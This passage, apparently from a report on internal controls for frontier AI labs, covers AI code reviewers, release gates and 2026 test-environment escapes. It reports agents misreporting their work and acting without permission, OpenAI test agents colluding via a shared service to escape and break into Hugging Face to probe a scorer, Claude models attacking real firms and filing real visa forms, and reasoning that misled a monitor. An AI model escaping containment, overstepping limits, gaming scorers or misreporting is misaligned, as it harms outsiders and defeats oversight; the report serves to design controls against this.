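A mediocre reviewer whose blind spots differ from the model's can help more than a good one who shares them. A person who misses 60% of faults, independently of the model, would bring the combined miss rate down to 6%, slightly lower than with the second agent. But the person has to read the change itself, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent missed.

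Nobody seems to have published how correlated the errors are between models that review training code, but there is evidence that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

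That 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The correlation of 0.6 in the example is a different quantity, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same change. A company can measure the correlation by planting faults in copies of old changes. If it plants 200 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20, independent reviewers would both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same 13, the correlation is about 0.6.

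Using a model from another company may not help much. In the set of 71 models, once Kim and colleagues had accounted for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different developers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers, so the problem could grow as models improve. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A model reviewing code could easily do the same.

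These figures all concern honest mistakes. If a model has a hidden loyalty and its copies review the code that trains its successor, they might all let the same fault through on purpose. The company should therefore count all copies of a model as one person in the table of duties, whatever names or roles it gives them. Each agent also needs its own account and a named person responsible for it.

### Why more agents can mean less checking

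Agents also behave differently in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

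The teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from how a single agent behaves.

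Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole and less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. Across the models, a single agent did about 24 points better than a team. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about four points. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task.

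The researchers tested review as a remedy, using separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these measures consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. This is a problem for a company that plans to meet objective 3 by adding reviewing agents, because its log would show that every review took place even if the reviews hadn't helped.

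The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system. But this agent could also edit any file, and segregation of duties forbids that combination. In a training run, it would be better to let the agent test everything and stop a launch, while a person approves any fix. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this division of duties. In the closest version they tested, programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, and this did not close the gap in the sepsis task. A company that uses it should therefore plant faults and check that the agent stops the launch.

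The study covers only Claude models and tasks that force a choice between safety and cost. Reviewing reward code may be easier in some respects, because a leak of private reasoning is a fault that nobody has to weigh against a budget. Agents are probably good at finding such faults, and companies should use them in addition to human approval of data, reward code and evaluations, not in place of it.

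### The control written out

The control below applies to runs that produce a model for release or wide internal use, and its numbers are illustrative. The limit of four joint misses out of 200 planted faults is 2%, which allows for a little correlation between reviewers.

| | Duties over a training run | AI agents as authors and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No one person can make a change to a run, approve it and judge its result. | No change to data, reward code or evaluations takes effect on the judgment of one model alone, however many copies review it. |
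| Who performs it | The permission system blocks forbidden pairs of duties. Its administrator holds none of the six duties. | A named person reads and approves the change. One agent tests the whole pipeline and can stop a launch but cannot edit files. |
| When | At every approval and launch. Emergency access ends after four hours, and someone who was not on duty reviews it within 24 hours. A risk manager checks all permissions monthly. | Before every merge and launch. Every three months, evaluators plant 200 faults in copies of old changes. |
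| What record remains | The author, approver, evaluator and release decision for each run, every change of permissions, and a full log of emergency access. | The agent's account, its model version, the person responsible for it, each review, and the faults that each reviewer missed. |
| What counts as failure | A forbidden pair of duties, a data source with no second approval, new reward code under emergency access, or a late review. | An approval by agents alone, an agent working under a person's login, or more than four planted faults that every reviewer missed. |

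## Evaluation before release: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

The fourth control objective is that no model enters use before it has passed set evaluations or a named person has signed an exception. It is meant to keep a company from releasing a model that behaves badly, which can happen even when the company knows exactly who changed the model. OpenAI has publicly explained two release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch.

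### An update that users liked

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, is an unusually candid account of how the update came to be released.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

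Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 15% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.645. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65. If feedback started with no weight, two changes that each added 15 percentage points would look fine separately but together would favor the flattering answer.

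OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations on the combined model, and expert testers spent time talking to it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style.

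The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. An auditor could have found the gap without running the model, by checking which test covered each rule in the Model Spec.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. Training had pushed the model toward answers that people rate highly, so high ratings in the test were weak evidence that the fault was absent.

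OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' unease alone, and it had no rule for how much unease should stop a launch. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, since experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many models that turn out fine.

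The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fairly quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

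An auditor would say the main deficiency was in the design of the review. Staff apparently ran the tests they were supposed to run, but the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or the testers' judgment. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

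### A model that OpenAI held back

Almost 17 months later, OpenAI did stop a launch, partly because of deception. On September 28, 2026, the day before it signed the White House Accord, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also describes the model going beyond its instructions without checking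 back.

These faults are worse in combination. A user can restore files from a backup if an agent deletes them without permission and says so. But if the agent reports that it only tidied a folder, the user may not find out until the backup has expired.

Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but that doesn't establish who made it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rates or the level it required, or to have said whether it set that level before seeing the results. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had not said whether the model could ever meet its requirements. Zeff reports that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models.

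Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful, but a company shouldn't rely on that alone. If each new model may be one percentage point worse than the last, five releases can take a deception rate from 2% to 7% without anyone breaking the rule. Small samples also make the comparison unreliable. If two models both have a true deception rate of 2.5% and each does 1,000 test tasks, their measured rates will differ by a percentage point or more about one time in six. A gate therefore also needs a fixed ceiling and enough tests to detect a real decline.

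OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI had fixed both faults or decided to tolerate what remained of them. An auditor would want results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, judged against the same limits. They would also want some new tests, because a team that knows which tests its last model failed will naturally train the next one to pass them.

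Other kinds of evidence can help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, a form of stress test for misaligned behavior. If GPT-6.2 asks permission in the fixed tests but employees' logs show it acting without asking in ordinary work, the logs should count for more.

### What a gate has to specify

OpenAI's two decisions suggest most of the rules a company should write down before it sees any evaluation results. The rules should identify one checkpoint, along with the system prompt, filters and tools that customers will get. The company can then compare hashes to check that the released file is the one the evaluators tested.

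The evaluations should cover every important rule the company has set for the model's behavior. Many companies already have policies that address part of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists the timing of evaluations, conditions for halting development, and an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities. Tests of behavior need the same effort as tests of capability, because an evaluator who gives an agent only easy tasks with clear instructions will learn little about whether it exceeds its authority.

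Evaluators have to allow for chance when they set the passing mark. Suppose a company will accept a model only if it misreports its work in fewer than 1% of tasks, and evaluators test it on 3,000 tasks. If they allow up to 30 misreports, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass more than half the time. If they allow only 20, that model would pass only about 3.5% of the time, but a better model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 8% of the time.

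A team that can keep trying may eventually get a bad model through. If it submits ten checkpoints, each with a true rate of 1%, and the company tests each on 3,000 new tasks, there is about a 30% chance that at least one passes. The company should record every attempt and require the team to explain what it fixed before trying again.

The release process also needs a rule for acting on expert testers' judgments. Before seeing any other results, ten testers could each write down whether they would release the model. If three or more said no, the developer would delay the launch while someone investigated. This might have given OpenAI a few days to work out what testers had noticed about GPT-4o, though it wouldn't have proved that the model was sycophantic.

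Anyone who worked on the evaluation should be able to object in writing and get a written answer before launch. Unresolved objections should go to the board committee. Outside evaluators could have the same right. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has begun hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

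An exception should state the failed or missing test, the reason for going ahead, the person responsible and the limits on use. It should also set an end date, because otherwise people will soon forget that it was an exception. For example, a company might let 200 employees use a model whose test of long tasks is incomplete, but only for two weeks and without access to the training code.

Finally, a model should be evaluated again after further fine-tuning or compression, and also when it is given a new tool. An agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions can do far more damage once it can send email or make payments, even if its weights haven't changed. Reports from users should also prompt a new evaluation. After the GPT-4o rollback, for example, a company would have good reason to run a new sycophancy test on every model still in use.

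### Behavior too rare to appear in a test

Even a careful gate will miss some rare behavior. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, the chance that it does so at least once in a test of 3,000 is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

Evaluators would need about 300,000 conversations to raise the chance of seeing the behavior at least once to 95%, and a person or an automated check would have to recognize it when it appeared. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the behavior would occur about 5,000 times a week.

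Evaluators are more likely to see the behavior if they test the situations most likely to bring it out, but they have to think of those situations first. If the behavior occurs once in every 1,000 conversations with people in acute distress, testing 3,000 such conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing it.

A gradual release helps find problems in situations that nobody thought to test. If 1% of those 500 million people got the new model for a week, the behavior would occur about 50 times, and monitoring would have a reasonable chance of catching it. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to everyone in two days, which left little time to catch problems this way. All of these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is not true of some models.

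### Who should decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a frontier model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these details may change.

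Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied when the company released Claude Opus 4, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has internal governance bodies review the safety argument for a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. Two named people are easier to hold responsible than a council, but an executive who wants to move quickly may find a council harder to pressure.

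In all three cases, people inside the company make the decision, and they have strong commercial reasons to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, where it usually announces products (杨, *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, 2026). An executive in that position may be able to hasten a release without overruling anyone, just by repeatedly asking whether one more test is really necessary.

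There is still a decent case for leaving the decision with executives. They can see the drawbacks of both releasing and delaying a model, and the board can dismiss them if they get it wrong. A safety team that takes the blame for every bad release but gets no credit for good ones will probably hold back too many releases. Delay can also be bad for safety, because it leaves customers using an older model that may be easier to misuse. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, for example, as much harder to trick into harmful behavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

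The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence that executives can resist the pressure, but resisting it was relatively easy in this case. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell after giving up the update. The pressure would be greater if a competitor had just taken the lead and the company had nothing else ready.

A reasonable compromise is to make it easier to stop a release than to approve one. Both the executive and the head of safety must sign off on a release, so either can block it alone. If they disagree, the executive can take the case to the board committee, which sees the failed test and the written objection before the model goes out and can approve or refuse the release. This only works if the board can also protect the head of safety's job and pay.

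### A gate before internal use

Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day, but undoing the work of a model that a company's own engineers have used for two months would be harder. If an agent with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults helps write training code, it may make changes nobody asked for and leave them out of its report. Cancelling the public release would not remove those changes.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue more broadly in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company may keep its most capable systems internal and use them to automate AI research. Each model would then speed up work on the next, while outsiders would know little about either. They warn that people could lose control of such systems, or that one company could gain enormous power unnoticed. Much of this could happen before a model reaches a gate at public release, and a model that is never released would not reach the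 gate.

Companies have begun to check models earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI reported adding an alignment evaluation that can block a model such as GPT-6 Astra before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behavior closely. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Google DeepMind has also extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly speed up AI research.

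Internal users often find a model's faults, so requiring the model to pass every release test before they can use it would be a mistake. A small group could start with a model that can read code but not change it, and a wider group could use it after it passes tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. The model should be given access to training code, reward code and evaluations last.

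Some checks have to come even earlier, because a model can act during its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI.

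OpenAI had already paused certain frontier runs for two weeks that summer after a security incident, and it held back some larger ones for longer while it set higher requirements. It restarted a large run on August 28. Pausing to set higher requirements is more useful than a fixed delay, provided the company records the requirements and the evidence that it met them.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. There was no model to test yet, so the natural condition for starting pretraining would be finishing a list of security and alignment work. Without such a list, an auditor could confirm only that six weeks had passed.

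Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The delay addresses the feedback that worries Stix and colleagues by giving evaluators time to look for problems before a model starts to influence its successor. But if the tests are unfinished on day 14, or have found something bad, the company should keep waiting by default. Two weeks may also be too short to test behavior on tasks that take days, so the company should record which evaluations it completed in that time.

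### The control written out

The control below applies the illustrative limit of 20 failures in 3,000 tasks separately to misreporting work and to exceeding instructions. For internal use, a smaller first test of 600 tasks allows at most one failure of each kind. A model with a true rate of 1% for one fault would pass that part of the test only about 2% of the time, but a fairly good model would also fail quite often. Failing a good model is acceptable if it means a few more days of restricted access.

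| | Release to customers | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No model reaches customers before it has passed every evaluation on the list or a named person has signed an exception. | No model can change code, data or checkpoints before it has passed tests of honesty and staying within its instructions. |
| Who performs it | Evaluators outside the training team run the tests. An executive and the head of safety both sign, and the board committee settles disagreements. | Evaluators run the first tests. The head of safety approves each increase in access, and the permission system enforces it. |
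| When | Before release, and again after fine-tuning, compression, a new tool or a serious report from users. One percent of users get the model for the first week. | Before the first employee outside the test group uses the model, before each increase in access, and at least 14 days before its use in capabilities research. |
| What record remains | The checkpoint's hash, the limits and the date they were set, every attempt, testers' written views, objections and answers, and signed exceptions with end dates. | The checkpoint, test results, users and permissions at each stage, and a log of everything the model changed. |
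| What counts as failure | More than 20 failures of either kind without an exception, a limit changed after the results came in, an unrecorded attempt, or an unanswered objection. | Access before a pass or a signed exception, more than one failure of either kind in 600 tasks with no restriction on use, or a wait that ended with tests unfinished. |

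## Keeping models inside their test environments: the incidents of 2026

A release gate depends on tests, so developers have to run a model before anyone knows what it can do. When they measure its hacking ability, they also turn off some of its safeguards to see what it could do without them. The test environment, or sandbox, has to keep the model away from other people's computers. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got outside their sandboxes, and the White House Accord's clause on unintended access followed.

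### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof.

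OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and used it to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

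Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose model it was. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

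OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, after the agents had turned to its internal systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, which helped the companies work out that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI traced the cause about a day after it started looking, but nine days after the break-in began.

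OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before that.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was. |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
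| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials. | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. |

The June 27 decision to let the run continue looks like the worst of these failures, because the detective control had worked and people had two weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

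The delay on July 19 also mattered because, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule could have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets, if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of its most severe.

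OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### What the agents were trying to do

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Early accounts had described them as looking for the benchmark's answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. About 1,200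 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Impossible tasks contributed to this. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some similar cheating.

The environment was faulty, but the models also went beyond the limits of the task to pursue their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued, while others refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Its behavior could still be misaligned, since misalignment doesn't require an intent to do damage.

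METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from July 7 to 13. It did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the dates of the missed warnings come from OpenAI's own account.

### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. That day, Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, which it disclosed on September 9.

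All four incidents occurred in environments built by the security company Irregular. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications after practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the State Department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, and that a test sent a made-up homicide report to Philadelphia authorities.

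Meta has disclosed a testing incident too, though Mascellino mentions it only briefly.

| Case | What the test allowed | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | An attack on a fictional target | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. | A closed network and a way to give up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An attack on a fictional company | It attacked a real company with the same name, took user data and deleted records. | A closed network and a list of permitted targets |
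| Claude Mythos 5 | An attack on a fictional company | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. | A closed network and live monitoring |
| Anthropic research model | An attack on a fictional target | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping. | A closed network and alerts on outgoing connections |
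| Visa forms | Work in practice environments | Agents filed one real application in May and 19 in August. | A block on real websites when a practice site fails |
| Meta | Mascellino does not say | Models reached beyond their test environment. | Containment of some kind |

Nineteen of the visa applications date from August, after Anthropic had disclosed the first three break-ins. Any fixes it had made to its hacking tests by then did not protect its other tests.

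### Faulty environment or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic said its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their environment, and they mostly described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

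Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the attack possible, but the model was also reckless. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

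Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented this case. The research model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic has not yet studied the January case in the same depth. In the visa case, the broken practice sites were a fault in the environment. How far the model was also at fault depends largely on whether it mistook the real site for a practice copy. Mascellino's account of Meta's case is too short to support a judgment either way.

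Containment does not require settling what the models believed. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four break-ins by its models. What a model believed matters more when deciding whether to use it elsewhere, because closing a network connection does not change how reckless the model is.

### What the controls should be

The environment should block every connection by default and permit only those on a short written list. The list has to account for indirect routes, since a permitted service that can reach the internet may let the model reach it too. OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network controls for high-risk work, so that a single unknown flaw is less likely to let a model out.

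Before each launch, a program inside the environment should try to contact an outside address that the company controls. If it succeeds, the launch stops. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection within seconds. It would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. To find such flaws, the company also needs security staff to attack the environment regularly.

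Agents on separate tasks should not share anything they can write to. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. Among 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average two will. If the agents can leave each other messages, one that finds a way out can tell the others how, and thousands may get out.

**Credentials** should work for only one test and expire when it ends. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the package service. A company can't do much about credentials that strangers have exposed online, such as the 14 for Hugging Face that an agent found, but a closed network keeps its models from using them.

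Each environment also needs a named owner in the company, even if a supplier built it. The owner confirms that the network check ran and keeps the environment on a central list. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the January incident. It then had to scan about 481 million transcripts and have Claude review 9.2 million of them. A complete list of environments and their outgoing connections would have given the search a much better starting point.

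Alarms must reach someone who can stop the test, and they should use network activity as well as the model's reasoning, because the reasoning can mislead a monitor more easily than a log of outgoing connections can. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

The company should write its stop rule before the test starts. Any responder should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should require someone else's approval and an explanation of the model's behavior. In early July, OpenAI fixed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests without understanding the wider problem. Models should also be able to report that a task is impossible and stop, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

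Finally, the company should have a duty to **tell affected outsiders**, who may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Three days is fairly quick for a full account, but a warning to change stolen passwords should go out sooner, so the company could send a short warning within 24 hours and the details later.

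### The reporting instruction of October 2026

The visa case led the administration's AI task force to issue its first instruction. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. Cross reports that the task force called this "not optional" and demanded cooperation with law enforcement.

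The legal force of the instruction was unclear. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. The task force had already demanded immediate reports, but one of its leaders, Emil Michael, still had to build the system to receive them.

It was also hard to tell what companies had to report. "Rogue behavior" clearly covers a break-in, but it could cover an agent that gets around a minor limit on its browsing tool. Anthropic included a case like that in its October disclosure. Stan's description of the planned system includes jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into misbehaving. If all of these count, a large developer might file thousands of reports, and the serious ones would be easy to miss.

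The task force also warned companies against "delayed notification", but a delay could be measured from the event or from its discovery. Measuring from the event would punish companies that search old records, as Anthropic did, while a company that never looked would have nothing to report. It would be better to measure from discovery and require regular searches. New York at least sets a definite limit of 72 hours for incident reports.

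Voluntary disclosure has left gaps. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year, or whether it had told the people affected. The office also asked whether the first three incidents were the only ones, which was a fair question given the January case.

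### Does isolation make tests unrealistic?

Real attackers use the internet to look things up and download tools. A model tested without internet access may seem less capable than it would be when a criminal uses it, and the company might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic raises this problem and wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

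Developers can supply much of what a model needs by giving each run its own saved web pages, a fixed set of software packages and fictional companies whose names don't match real ones. These substitutes take work to build and go out of date, but they seem worthwhile when the model being tested might break into someone else's database.

Isolating a test from the internet protects outsiders, and it can also keep the test accurate. ExploitGym was supposed to measure whether a model could exploit a particular flaw. Once agents had worked out the flags from public code and shared the method, a correct flag no longer showed that an agent could exploit the flaw.

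Some questions, such as how an agent behaves on ordinary websites, require the real internet. Developers can study those separately, keeping the usual safeguards on, giving the agent read-only access and having a person watch. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a test with safeguards on can't measure the most a model could do without them, and the company should allow for the remaining uncertainty when setting the limits at its release gate.

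Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* says that Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests under new controls. It also says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Outside evaluators therefore need the same controls as developers.

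### The control written out

The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the 30-minute limit, which follows OpenAI's new rule.

| | The boundary of a test | The response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A model under test reaches only the systems on the test's written list. | Staff stop a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show it is false, and affected outsiders hear within 24 hours of discovery. |
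| Who performs it | A named owner approves the list, and two separate network layers enforce it. Security staff outside the evaluation team attack the environment. | The responder on duty can stop any test alone. The head of safety approves a restart. |
| When | A connection check runs before every launch and every hour afterwards. Security staff attack the environment every three months and after major changes. | At any hour. Staff also search old test records every month for breaches that the alarms missed. |
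| What record remains | The owner, permitted systems, credentials, check results and a log of every connection attempt that the model cannot edit. | Each alert and decision with its time and reason, the notices sent, and an explanation of the model's behavior before any restart. |
| What counts as failure | A connection outside the list, an environment without an owner, a credential that works after the test, or a launch after a failed check. | A test still running 30 minutes after an unresolved severe alert, a restart without an explanation, or a late notice. |

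## How an auditor would test the controls: one training run worked through

An auditor has to find out whether a company's written controls work. The example below follows an outside auditor through one training run at Larch, a fictional company whose figures are all illustrative. Most of the tests come from two published guides. Gomez and colleagues end their paper on internal audit with a table that matches evidence to tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that sets security standards, gives much longer lists of audit steps in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

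### Checking that the records are complete

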